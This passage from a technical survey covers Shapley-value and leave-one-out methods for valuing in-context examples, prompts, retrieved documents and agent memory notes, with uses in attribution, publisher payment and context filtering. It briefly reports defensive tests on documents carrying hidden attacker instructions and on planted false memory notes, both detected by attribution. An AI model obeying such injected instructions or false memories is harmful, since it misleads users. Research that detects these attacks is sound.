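| Conditional accuracy | 66.8 | 36.7 |
| Average with the example minus average without it | 65.7 | 37.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 61.8 | 39.2 |

DemoShapley beats conditional accuracy by about two points in the first test and four in the second. By the identity above, the scores in the third and fourth rows should rank examples almost identically if they use the same prompts of fixed size. Yet their results differ by as much as 11 points in a single combination. Much of the variation in the table is therefore probably noise, and DemoShapley's leads may be too.

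The columns differ far more than the methods do. On the toxicity task, the lowest-valued examples reduced Llama 3's score to 21%, much worse than a coin flip. Bad examples can mislead a model, and all of these methods identify them to some degree.

In another test, ten of 100 examples had their labels flipped. The 20 examples with the lowest DemoShapley values included five to seven of the flipped ones, depending on the task and model, compared with two expected by chance. The 20 examples ranked lowest by conditional accuracy included five or six.

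DemoShapley also needs many model calls because it samples permutations. With ten examples per prompt, observing each of 100 candidates 50 times takes 500 prompts with conditional accuracy and about 5,000 with DemoShapley. With 100 validation questions, that is 50,000 model calls for conditional accuracy and about 500,000 for DemoShapley. However, each of DemoShapley's observations is less noisy.

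### Shapley values for whole prompts

The item can also be a complete prompt. *Prompt Valuation Based on Shapley Values* used ChatGPT to write many short phrases that ask for the sentiment of a film review, ran BERT with each phrase separately, and combined the answers from the chosen phrases by vote. Using fewer than 200 high-valued phrases gave 78.9% accuracy on SST-2, compared with 63.2% for a hand-written phrase and 80.9% for AutoPrompt, an automatic search method that needs access to the model's gradients.

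For GPT-3.5, the same paper valued another team's worked examples, which spelled out the reasoning. It sorted them by value and added them to the prompt one by one. Accuracy rose from 55.5% with all the examples to 64.2% with the best selection on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, and from 69.1% to 71.8% on a test of reasoning about dates. Selecting from three other published sets of examples with reasoning raised AQuA accuracy by between 1.5 and 3.1 points.

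These figures are the highest points on the curves, so they overstate the gains a developer should expect on new questions. A developer also would not need Shapley values to find the best selection. The AQuA prompt had four examples and the date prompt six, which gives only 16 and 64 possible subsets. An exact Shapley calculation evaluates all of them, so the developer could keep the best one.

Computation is a bigger problem with many phrases, so the paper trains a regression to predict a phrase's value from its embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. On 100 new phrases for the same task, the predictions had correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 with values estimated by extensive sampling. This method does not extend to worked examples for large models, because there are usually too few examples to train a predictor.

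### Do the gains persist on newer models?

GPT-J and OPT-13B are now outdated. Most tests on later models use other selection methods, so they are only indirect evidence about these scores, but several give reason to doubt that choosing examples carefully still helps much.

Strong models may not need examples for mathematics. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and other open models on two sets of mathematics problems. It compared a bare instruction to reason step by step with prompts that added eight examples, chosen by seven methods including random choice. In most cases the examples made no difference or lowered accuracy. Earlier gains had come partly from grading software that took the last number in an answer as the result. Examples led the models to put the result last, and the advantage disappeared once the software read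 the answers correctly. Replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" usually did little harm, which suggests that the models largely ignored the examples. Older or weaker models such as Llama 2 7B still benefited clearly.

Examples can hurt models trained to reason at length. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), one worked example lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and three examples lowered it by up to 35 percent. The drops were smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Selecting examples by conditional accuracy would still put the top 20 in the prompt in such a case, because the method doesn't measure accuracy with no examples.

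Where examples do help, the benefit of choosing them well also shrinks as models get stronger. *D.Va* (2025), a selection method that tests examples on validation questions, beat the next-best method by 3.9% on Llama 3.2 1B and by 1.3% on Llama 3.1 8B. The benefit shrinks further as prompts get longer. Across 18 datasets, *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) found no significant gain from elaborate selection over random choice once the prompt held many examples. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) reached a similar result and recommends mostly random examples. The same random examples can serve every question, so the system can process them once and reuse the result.

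Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Few to Many*, reached a more favourable conclusion with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They evaluated random subsets of examples, fitted a nonlinear surrogate to the results and used it to rank the examples. On one task, fewer than 20 top-ranked examples did almost as well as all 42. They then searched directly for a good subset, using 32 evaluations per round. On 16 reasoning tasks, the first round of selection raised average accuracy from 79.6% to 82.1%. Most of that gain came from one task, on tracking shuffled objects, where accuracy rose from 62.3% to 95.8%. The average gain on the other 15 tasks was about 0.4 points. Having the model rewrite the examples' reasoning, with the selected set as a guide, produced larger gains and brought the average to 87.1% after two rounds.

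Example selection remains most promising for small models. *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (2025) treats each possible subset as a slot machine with an unknown payout, and spends model calls on the subsets that are hardest to tell apart. Its method, CASE, uses a linear model to predict how well each subset will perform. V, Levi and Anand (2026), in *Data Efficient Sample Selection for In-Context Learning*, argue that a linear model cannot capture how examples combine, and replace it with a small neural network. On Llama 3.2 3B, their method chose one fixed set of examples that scored 69.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 67.0% for CASE and 63.2% for a standard set. It used 2,600 model calls, a quarter as many as CASE. Choosing a different set for each question raised accuracy to 75.7%.

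In the same test, the model scored only 37.4% without examples. Cheng and colleagues found that this model did best without examples once the grading was fixed, so part of the gain from examples in the newer test may again come from showing the model the answer format. This problem affects the comparison between sets of examples less.

The clearest recent gain comes from robotics. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Is Not Useful*, studied a simulated robot arm whose control model looks up recorded demonstrations. The model relies heavily on these demonstrations and almost always failed when given ones from the wrong task. For each task, Li and colleagues tested 60 random pools of five demonstrations, drawn from 20, ten times each, and fitted a linear surrogate to the success rates. Because every pool had five members, the surrogate's scores measure the effect of swapping one demonstration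 for another, as conditional accuracy does, and add up to zero.

Across 19 tasks, 66.4% of attempts succeeded with the five highest-valued demonstrations, compared with 55.5% with random pools and 43.8% with the five lowest-valued. These attempts began from starting positions not used in the scoring. The usual method, choosing the demonstrations that look most like the current scene, gave 55.7%, about the same as random pools. Li and colleagues also tried pools of ten on seven of the tasks, and the advantage over choosing by similarity disappeared. They had limited the study to tasks of medium difficulty, where the choice of demonstrations could affect success.

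The individual scores were still very noisy. When Li and colleagues computed them separately from two halves of the starting positions, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.14. The top five demonstrations were good as a group, but a developer could not confidently pick the best one. Scoring took 600 attempts per task. Trying ten random pools ten times each and keeping the best pool took 100 attempts and achieved about two-thirds of scoring's gain over choosing by similarity, without valuing any individual demonstration.

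## How is credit for an answer divided among retrieved documents?

Many people accept an AI search engine's answer without opening any of the documents it retrieved, so the publishers of those documents want payment for their part in the answer. Developers want to know which document to blame when the answer is wrong. Both need a separate score for each document on each question, because a document's contribution depends on the question and on what the other documents contain. Exact Shapley values can be computed for one question with ten documents, but not for the millions of questions a search engine handles.

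### Probable answers and good answers

Researchers use two utilities for a subset of documents. The probability utility measures how likely the model is to repeat its original answer when the prompt contains only that subset. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each token of that answer, given the tokens before it. The quality utility is the score that a grader, usually another language model, gives to a new answer written from the subset.

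The two can disagree about the same document. Suppose someone asks when a museum opened. The search returns a blog with the wrong year, 1978, and the museum's website with the right one, 1987, and the model answers 1978. The figures in the table are invented, and they are plain probabilities instead of logarithms to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Documents in the prompt | Probability of the answer "1978" | Quality of the new answer |
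|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0 |
| blog | 0.9 | 0 |
| website | 0.1 | 1 |
| blog and website | 0.7 | 0 |

With the probability utility, the blog's Shapley value is 0.7 and the website's is −0.1. With the quality utility, the blog's value is −0.5 and the website's is 0.5. A developer tracing the error needs the probability utility, which gives the blog the higher value. A company that paid sources by their probability-utility scores would reward the blog for misleading the company's users.

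*CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes a related case, in which the model misreads a correct document. No source supports the model's statement, but the probability utility still identifies the misread passage. The paper also reports tests on documents in which an attacker had hidden an instruction to the model. The hidden instruction had the highest score more than 95% of the time, which is useful for catching attacks but would be absurd as a basis for payment.

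The probability utility takes one model call per subset and doesn't require generating new text, but it needs the probabilities of individual tokens, which some companies don't provide. The quality utility works with any model, but it takes at least two calls per subset, and the grades are noisy.

### ContextCite

ContextCite, from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, approximates the probability utility with a linear surrogate. It usually scores sentences rather than whole documents. It draws random subsets that include each sentence with probability 1/2 and computes the probability p of the original answer for each subset. It then fits the surrogate to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

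Log-odds suit a linear model better than probabilities, which can't go above 1. Suppose the log-odds are −4 with no sentences, and that one sentence adds 3 and another adds 6. The first sentence raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.27 on its own, but only from 0.88 to 0.99 if the other is already there. In both cases it adds 3 to the log-odds, as a linear model assumes.

In one ContextCite example, 32 random subsets were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Like many datamodels, ContextCite can work with fewer subsets than items because it penalizes large coefficients. Its penalty, known as LASSO, is proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and sets most of them to exactly zero. The penalty works because an answer usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In the example, two sentences were mainly responsible, so the log-odds fell into four clusters, one for each combination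 of the two being present or absent. Each subset includes or omits each sentence at random, so an irrelevant sentence's pattern of inclusion across the 32 subsets is unlikely to match the rises and falls in the log-odds. The fit should need more subsets when an answer draws on many sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the probability of the original answer fell. They used Llama 3 8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini on three datasets. With 32 subsets, ContextCite did as well as or better than four alternatives, including leave-one-out, which needs an evaluation for every sentence. They did not compare ContextCite with exact Shapley values, which would take too much computation for a text of 98 sentences.

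### How close the estimates come to exact values

In *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) made that comparison with whole documents. They took 100 questions from each of two datasets, one general and one biomedical, and paired each question with ten documents: five relevant, four on the same topic but unhelpful, and one irrelevant. They computed exact Shapley values for the probability utility from all 1,024 subsets, then limited each less compute-intensive method to 32, 64 or 100 evaluations.

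Kernel SHAP, the weighted regression described earlier, came closest to the exact ranking, with ContextCite just behind. Most methods picked the same most important document as the exact calculation more than 80% of the time.

Their second test measured how well each method identifies the documents that matter most together. For each k from 2 to 5, they searched every group of k documents for the one whose removal lowered the utility most. They then calculated what fraction of that group was among the method's k highest-scoring documents. The table averages the results on the general dataset over three small models and the four values of k. Choosing documents at random would score 0.35.

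| Method | 32 evaluations | 64 evaluations | 100 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ContextCite | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Truncated permutation sampling | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Beta Shapley | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Exact Shapley values scored 0.76, and leave-one-out, with 11 evaluations, scored 0.57. The two regression methods did about as well as the exact calculation while using a tenth as many evaluations. Permutation sampling was at a disadvantage because 32 evaluations cover only about three orders of ten documents. ContextCite matched the exact Shapley values on this test, even though its regression weights every subset equally and so estimates something closer to Banzhaf values.

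*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* uses the same regression, Kernel SHAP, with a budget of ten model calls per document, or 100 calls for ten documents. It runs the regression repeatedly on random portions of the evaluated subsets. Averaging these runs brought the estimates closer to the exact values without any more model calls.

Even exact Shapley values missed about a quarter of the most damaging documents. Nematov and colleagues attribute this to dependencies between documents. Shapley's axioms hold for any utility, additive or not, so such interactions don't violate them, contrary to their claim. The misses occur because the scores of separate documents don't determine the effect of removing several together, as the earlier example with two copies showed.

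### Copies, complements and chains

Nematov and colleagues then wrote questions about fictional places and people, so that the model could not answer from memory. They supplied two useful documents and eight useless ones with each question. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the useful pair.

When the two useful documents were near-copies, whichever came first in the prompt received the higher score. One pair described the same greeting in different words, and the model's answer followed the wording of the first document, with "touching elbows while saying" in one order and "the elbow-touch greeting" in the other. The probability utility depends on the exact words of the answer, so the scores probably reflect which document supplied the phrasing as well as which supplied the fact. If two news agencies reported the same event and a search engine paid them according to these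 scores, the one listed first would earn more.

When each document held half of the answer, all the methods found both documents. Nematov and colleagues point out that the scores for such a pair can look like the scores for two copies of one document. The utilities of the subsets could separate the two cases, because either copy alone nearly matches the pair, while either half alone does not. In the example they show, the question asked which two functions a magic loom performs, and the model replied only that it performs two functions, so the scores divide credit for a sentence that doesn't answer the question.

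The methods did worst when one document was useful only with the other. One question asked for the salary of a planet's most popular actor. Document A named the actor and document B gave that actor's salary. If neither were any use alone, each would have a Shapley value of half the total. All the methods favoured B, in both orders, as they did on average across the 20 questions of this type for all three models. This is likely because B contains both the actor's name and the salary, so B alone makes most of the original sentence probable. If A alone achieved 10% of the gain and B alone 60%, A's Shapley value would be 25% and B's 75%. The averaging is correct, but the utility doesn't account for the model having no grounds for choosing this actor without A.

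### Choosing which subsets to test

ContextCite picks its subsets at random, without using earlier results. CAMAB, introduced in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025), uses the results so far to choose the next subset. Like ContextCite, it assumes that the utility is roughly a sum of amounts for each sentence, and it maintains a probability distribution over these amounts. In each round it samples an amount for every sentence from this distribution, puts the sentences with positive amounts in the prompt, measures the average log-probability of the original answer, and updates the distribution. As a result, it soon stops including clearly useless sentences and keeps testing those whose value is uncertain.

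Pan and colleagues removed the three sentences each method ranked highest and measured how similar the new answer was to the original. Lower similarity means the method had found more important sentences. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, CAMAB reached 0.42 with 40 model calls. Kernel SHAP reached 0.47 with 40 calls and 0.44 with 60, and ContextCite reached 0.53 with 60. On news summaries, CAMAB and Kernel SHAP were about equal. People had marked the sentences that support each HotpotQA answer. In a sample of 200 questions, CAMAB's top sentence was one of these 78% of the time, compared with 68% for Kernel SHAP.

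Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the search can settle on a poor solution and Kernel SHAP and ContextCite may give better scores when the budget is large. These tests also don't measure agreement with exact Shapley values, because 40 sentences have about a trillion subsets, too many to test. We shouldn't expect close agreement, because CAMAB mostly tests subsets full of sentences that already look useful. When sentences interact, its scores are therefore no longer averages over random subsets.

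*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids evaluating subsets with the language model. It scores single tokens, which helps when a user wants the source of one number or name. For every token in the documents, it stores a numerical representation of the preceding text. To explain a token in the answer, it finds the stored passages most similar to the text before that token, and each counts as a vote for the token that followed it. This is a weighted nearest-neighbour classifier, so a fast exact formula gives the Shapley values. On two benchmarks, accuracy was 11 to 23% higher than with earlier methods. As with the nearest-neighbour methods for training data, the values are exact only for the classifier, which stands in for the language model. A token can get positive credit only if it is identical to the one in the answer, so a document with "fifty million" gets none for an answer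 of "50 million".

### Paying the sources

The payment schemes in use in late 2026 give publishers little insight into what their content is worth. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) describes direct deals worth up to $50 million a year, which go mostly to the largest groups, and charges as low as a tenth of a cent per page. Google is testing payments for content that "significantly" contributes to an AI answer, but *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that publishers see a monthly total and no account of how Google calculated it. About 100 publishers take part, and payouts vary widely, according to *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). How to measure value is still an open question, according to *AI answers run on a library nobody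 is paying for* (Pachal, 2026).

Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, propose to use Shapley values with the quality utility. If a question brings in revenue r and the platform passes on a share β, document i receives

β × r × φ(i) / Σ φ(j)

where the sum runs over the retrieved documents. Subscription revenue works the same way, with each document's values averaged over many questions.

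They tested this on Amazon product reviews, with two questions about each of 24 products. For each question, GPT-4o summarized the eight most relevant reviews, then graded from 0 to 10 how much relevant information the summary covered. Computing exact values required a summary of each of the 255 non-empty subsets of those reviews. GPT-4o graded each summary four times to reduce noise, so each question took 1,275 model calls and cost about $1.30.

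For a question about the quality of a game controller, the eight values added up to 9.00. The highest was 1.83, for a review that compared the controller with a faulty one bought elsewhere. The lowest was 0.17, for a review that mostly praised the shipping.

The search engine Perplexity handled 400 million questions a month in early 2025. At $1.30 a question, this would have cost more than $520 million a month. A much cheaper model would have cut the cost to $8.3 million, roughly the company's entire monthly revenue.

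### Cluster Shapley

Ye and Yoganarasimhan reduce the computation by assuming that similar documents deserve similar values. Their method, Cluster Shapley, groups documents whose embeddings lie within a chosen distance of each other. It joins each group into one long document, computes exact Shapley values for the groups, and splits each group's value equally among its members. In the controller example, the eight reviews formed six groups, so the method evaluated 63 subsets instead of 255. Two reviews that praised the low price had exact values of 0.59 and 0.53, and Cluster Shapley gave each 0.58.

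The table compares Cluster Shapley, at four distances, with two rules that platforms could apply with almost no computation. One divides credit equally, and the other divides it in proportion to how closely each review matches the question. Errors are measured against the exact values, which averaged 1.08 points.

| Rule | Subsets evaluated | Average error in points | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
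| Equal division | at most 1 | 0.33 | 158% |
| Relevance weighting | at most 1 | 0.34 | 32% |
| Cluster Shapley, distance 0.70 | 5 | 0.23 | 26% |
| Cluster Shapley, distance 0.50 | 46 | 0.19 | 21% |
| Cluster Shapley, distance 0.20 | 153 | 0.09 | 12% |
| Cluster Shapley, distance 0.01 | 196 | 0.04 | 7% |

Equal division and relevance weighting have almost the same average error in points, but equal division's average percentage error (last column) is five times as large. The percentage depends heavily on reviews with values near zero. In the controller example, equal division gives every review 1.125 points. For the review worth 0.17, that is an error of 562%, which accounts for well over half of the question's average percentage error. Equal division gives the least useful sources many times the credit they are worth, but the excess is small in points.

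Relevance weighting can give credit to a document that matches the question but plays no part in the answer. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* found that models relied heavily on some documents and hardly at all on the rest, and that the search's top-ranked document often had no effect.

Cluster Shapley clearly improves on the simple rules, but accurate values still take a lot of computation. Reaching an average error of 12% takes 60% of the computation needed for exact values, or roughly 80 cents per question at the prices above. With few subsets, the usual estimators (permutation sampling, its truncated version and Kernel SHAP) all had average errors above 0.4 points, higher than the error from equal division. They matched Cluster Shapley at around 150 subsets. The test reused one stored score for each subset, so these errors don't include the difference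 between two exact calculations that each use new summaries and grades.

Cluster Shapley can go wrong in two ways. It can group documents whose texts are similar but whose values are very different. In the museum example, the blog and the website could contain the same sentence with different years, and the method would then give them equal credit. It can also fail to group documents that share a fact but not a style. If three documents contain the same fact and only two of them are grouped, those two get a quarter of the credit each and the third gets half, instead of a third each.

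### MaxShapley

Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MAXSHAPLEY*, avoid evaluating subsets by defining a utility that has a simple formula. A language model breaks the finished answer into key points and then scores how well each document supports each point. The utility of a subset S is

v(S) = Σ wⱼ × (the highest score for point j among the documents in S)

where wⱼ is the weight of key point j. Patel and colleagues gave every point the same weight in their experiments. By linearity, the program can compute the Shapley values for each key point separately and add them up.

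Suppose three documents support a key point with scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. We can divide the range from 0 to 0.9 into three segments of 0.3. All three documents cover the lowest segment. If we add the documents in random order, the first one added gets the credit for that segment. Each is equally likely to be first, so each gets 0.10 on average. Only two documents cover the middle segment, so they get 0.15 each. Only the strongest document covers the top segment, so it gets the full 0.30. The shares are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.55, which add up to 0.9. To compute these shares, a program only has to sort the scores and go through them once.

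With six documents and five key points, MaxShapley needs 30 scoring calls if each call scores one document on one key point. It needs five if each call covers one key point for all the documents, or six if each call covers one document for all the key points. It also needs a step that splits the answer into key points. Computing exact Shapley values with the quality utility requires generating a new answer and grading it at least once for every subset of the six documents.

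Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on about 100 questions from each of three datasets, with six documents per question. They compared its ranking of the documents with the exact ranking using Kendall's correlation, where 0.5 means that, ties aside, two rankings agree on three quarters of all pairs. The correlation exceeded 0.5 on two datasets and was lower on the third, which had more confusing documents. MaxShapley used less than 6% of the tokens of the exact calculation, and Kernel SHAP needed four to nine times as many tokens as MaxShapley to reach the same correlation.

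This correlation compares two different utilities, so it doesn't measure estimation error. MaxShapley's values are exact for its own utility. On two of the datasets, its top documents matched human relevance judgments better than the exact calculation's did, even though the grader in the exact calculation could see a reference answer. Patel and colleagues attribute this to noisy grading of whole answers. In one case, the grader gave average grades of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers that a person would consider equivalent.

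The simple formula assumes away several things that matter for payment:

- A second source that confirms a key point adds nothing to the utility, although confirmation may be why a reader trusts the answer. Patel and colleagues suggest extending the method to reward it.
- The method scores each document separately, so it can miss documents that are useful only together. In the salary example, the document that names the most popular actor gets little credit unless that fact is a key point of its own.
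- No document can have a negative value. In the museum example, the key point would be that the museum opened in 1978. The blog supports this and the website does not, so the blog would get all the credit, unless the scoring prompt also asks about accuracy.
- The scores measure support, whether or not the document influenced the answer. A document earns credit for a fact that the model took from another source or already knew.

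Payments also give publishers a reason to change what they publish. Ye and Yoganarasimhan argue that Shapley values encourage original work, because each of many similar documents is worth little. However, a publisher can still earn more in total by posting copies. If two publishers each supply the same fact, each earns half the credit. If one of them posts its text on a second site and the search returns all three documents, that publisher earns two thirds. Cluster Shapley and MaxShapley both give this result. Treating each publisher's documents as a single item would restore the even split, provided the search engine knows who owns which site.

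## Does dropping low-valued retrieved documents improve answers?

A developer can compute values for crediting publishers after the model answers, but to improve the answer, they need the values earlier, when choosing which retrieved documents to put in the prompt. The utility should measure whether the answer is correct, but nobody has the correct answer when a user asks a new question. Computing the values also takes many model calls. For one question with ten retrieved documents, leave-one-out values require 11 evaluations and exact Shapley values require 1,024.

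Most systems avoid both problems by using a reranker, a small model that scores each document's relevance to the question, and keeping the k highest-scoring documents. The right k is hard to choose. With one standard reranker, it was 1 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and 10 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. *Influence Guided Context Selection for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports these results and proposes a rule that needs no k.

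### Keep what scores above zero

Their contextual influence value is a leave-one-out value for a retrieved passage:

influence(i) = v(C) − v(C without i)

Here C is the full list of retrieved passages, and the utility v is the negative of the model's loss on the correct answer, so it is higher when the model gives that answer a higher probability. A passage's value involves no averaging over random subsets. The rule keeps every passage with a value above zero.

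Deng and colleagues justify the rule by treating a set's worth as the sum of its members' values. That sum is largest when the set contains every passage with a positive value. The argument is exact for an additive utility, but in the three-item example the rule drops both copies and keeps only C, which lowers the utility from 1 to 1/3.

To prevent this, Deng and colleagues remove passages that duplicate another's meaning before computing the values. With B removed, A's value is 2/3 and C's is 1/3, and the rule correctly keeps both.

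Removing duplicates does not help when passages overlap only in part. Suppose an answer needs three facts. One passage contains the first and second, another the second and third, and another the first and third. Every fact appears twice, so removing any single passage loses no facts. All three leave-one-out values are therefore zero, and the rule drops all three passages.

Values of exactly zero are probably rare, because a second mention of a fact often makes the model slightly more confident. Overlapping passages would then have small positive values, and the rule would keep or drop them based on the sign of a tiny number. The rule does better with passages that are useful only together. If a question needs one passage for an actor's name and another for that actor's salary, removing either loses the whole gain, so both have high values and are kept.

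### Predicting the values

Correct answers aren't available for new questions, so Deng and colleagues train a small model to predict the values. BERT reads the question together with each passage, further layers compare the passages, and a final layer scores each one. They compute the true values for the training questions, which have known answers, and train the model to match them. With ten passages for each of the roughly 79,000 training questions in Natural Questions, computing the values takes about 870,000 evaluations. At answering time, the predictor runs once and the language model evaluates no subsets.

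About 80% of the passages had values near zero. On Natural Questions, with values scaled to a range from −1 to 1, 78% were within 0.1 of zero and only 3.4% were more than 0.3 away. The Shapley values in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* showed a similar pattern.

A predictor trained on such data can do well by predicting zero for everything, so Deng and colleagues discarded many of the uninformative training questions and made new training examples by mixing useful passages with passages retrieved for an unrelated question. Without this step, the model's accuracy on Natural Questions after filtering was 37.7%, barely above the 37.0% it reached with all ten passages.

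The rule removes harmful passages but keeps many that make almost no difference. On average, about five of every ten passages had positive values, so the rule keeps about half. If 78% of passages have values near zero, at most 22% are clearly useful, so more than half of the passages the rule keeps must have values near zero.

A second version of the predictor needs no precomputed values. It learns directly from the language model's answers, with a reward when the kept passages lead to the correct answer and a penalty when the dropped passages could also have led to it. Unlike leave-one-out, this penalty favors keeping passages that contain the same fact. If the predictor drops one of two such passages, the dropped passage could still supply the answer, so training pushes the predictor to keep both.

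### Results on eight tasks

Deng and colleagues retrieved ten passages per question from Wikipedia. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. The reranker kept five passages, and the predicted values come from the first version of the predictor. The true values use the correct answers to the test questions, so they serve only as a reference. Scores are percentages and measure exact match with the correct answer, word overlap or accuracy, depending on the task.

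| Task | No passages | All ten | Reranker | Predicted values | True values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 20.6 | 37.0 | 39.1 | 42.5 | 45.8 |
| TriviaQA | 52.9 | 62.4 | 64.2 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| WebQA | 16.4 | 18.2 | 18.9 | 24.8 | 27.8 |
| HotpotQA | 24.3 | 41.0 | 42.0 | 47.5 | 48.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 23.5 | 24.4 | 25.9 | 26.0 | 30.7 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 71.5 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 91.4 | 94.6 |
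| TruthfulQA | 30.1 | 27.1 | 28.6 | 31.0 | 32.1 |
| ASQA (long answers) | 31.3 | 34.7 | 34.0 | 34.8 | 35.7 |

Filtering passages by predicted value beat using all ten on every task, by 4 points on average. The gains were large on the first four tasks but at most 1.6 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, FEVER and ASQA.

Retrieval lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, from 30.1% with no passages to 27.1% with all ten. Filtering out low-valued passages raised it to 31.0%, but that is about four more correct answers out of 408 than with no passages, which is well within chance.

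With Qwen2.5 7B, the other model tested, filtering by predicted values raised the Natural Questions score from 38.5% to 47.4%. On TruthfulQA, filtering by predicted values scored 28.8%, slightly above the 28.6% from filtering by true leave-one-out values, so using the true values does not give an upper limit on what filtering can achieve.

Filtering also saved time, because the language model had less text to process. On Natural Questions, selecting passages and generating the answer took 253 milliseconds with the predictor and 320 with all ten passages. With 50 passages, it took 481 milliseconds with the predictor and 811 without filtering. RankGPT, which uses a language model to sort the passages, took 1,437 milliseconds.

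### Does averaging over subsets choose better?

Two papers from 2026 compare Shapley and leave-one-out scores as ways to choose what stays in a prompt. *Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) scores single sentences. It trains a network with three million parameters to output a utility for any set of sentences, given the question. People marked the sentences that support the answer, and training pushes the Shapley values of those sentences above those of the others. Each evaluation uses this small network instead of a language model, so 50 random orders of the sentences for each of 612 questions took 2.5 seconds in total, excluding the time to compute sentence embeddings.

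The comparison used the same network throughout and changed only how the scores were computed from it. Ranking accuracy is the chance that a supporting sentence ranks above a non-supporting one. The last two rows show how many of five relevant sentences hidden in a long unrelated text remained when only 10% to 30% of the text was kept.

| Test | Shapley | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, ranking accuracy | 0.784 | 0.779 |
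| MS MARCO (web search questions), ranking accuracy | 0.773 | 0.773 |
| Hidden sentences, 50 random orders | 0.655 | 0.685 |
| Hidden sentences, 1,000 random orders | 0.688 | 0.685 |

Shapley and leave-one-out are practically tied, and leave-one-out took less than half the time on HotpotQA. If anything, the test should favour Shapley, since the network learned from Shapley values.

Chen and colleagues argue that leave-one-out would fail when sentences repeat each other, and they constructed an example to show it. The question asks for the current dose of a painkiller and who issued it. Of ten sentences, two give the new dose and two name the issuer. These four sentences have Shapley scores between 0.5 and 0.8 but leave-one-out scores between −0.1 and 0.1. Both issuer sentences have leave-one-out scores of zero or below after rounding, so keeping only sentences with clearly positive leave-one-out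 scores would lose half of the answer.

The other comparison concerns an agent's memory, the notes that a language model stores from earlier conversations and retrieves when they seem relevant. *MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) planted one or two false notes among five retrieved ones, in 745 cases built from long dialogues. The method estimates each note's Shapley value from 16 random orders, using answer correctness as the utility, and flags notes with clearly negative values. It then removes the flagged notes one by one, starting with the worst, and keeps the removal that gives the best answer.

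The planted notes fell into three groups. The table gives the share of cases in which removing notes restored the correct answer.

| Planted notes | Cases | Shapley | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false note | 375 | 89.6% | 87.2% |
| Two notes with the same false claim | 285 | 68.4% | 6.3% |
| All cases, including pairs that do harm together | 745 | 82.3% | 56.8% |

Almost all of the Shapley value's advantage over leave-one-out comes from cases where a false claim is repeated. If two notes make the same false claim, each has a leave-one-out value of zero because removing one leaves the other in place, while their Shapley values split the loss equally. They are like the two copies in the three-item example, except that they lower the score instead of raising it. When only one note is false, leave-one-out does nearly as well.

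Testing the removal of every single note and every pair is an alternative to Shapley values. With seven notes, this takes 29 different evaluations, compared with 8 for leave-one-out and up to 80 for Shapley values estimated from 16 random orders. It would cover all the planted faults because none involved more than two notes. All of these methods need the correct answer, so they suit a developer tracing a known mistake. They can't filter notes for a new question unless someone trains a predictor.

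### Filters that learn from subsets

Several other filters learn from subset scores in advance. In *RepoShapley*, Huo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) train a filter to choose which pieces of a software project to show a code-completion model. They fit a simple surrogate model that allows pieces to overlap or conflict, compute exact Shapley values from it, and check a few candidate combinations with the real model. They then train the filter on the chosen combinations, and report better completions and less harmful context.

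*EnComp* (2026) uses a rule closer to that of Deng and colleagues. A small model predicts each sentence's contribution score, and the filter keeps sentences whose positive scores exceed a threshold.

*Rethinking the Reranker* (2026) scores sets of documents instead of single documents. For each training question, it samples eight sets of five documents from the 25 retrieved, has the language model answer ten times with each set, and trains the selector on each set's share of correct answers. Because the score belongs to the whole set, two good but redundant documents don't both get full credit. The method requires 80 answers per training question.

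### Do strong models still benefit?

Deng and colleagues tested models with seven or eight billion parameters. Chen and colleagues tried their sentence filter with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model. The filter cut the text by about half, and exact-match accuracy fell on all three question sets.

| Dataset | Full text | Half, chosen by Shapley score | Half, chosen by word matching |
|---|---|---|---|
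| HotpotQA | 79.1 | 77.4 | 73.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 85.9 | 85.2 | 76.7 |
| MuSiQue | 53.3 | 46.6 | 37.2 |

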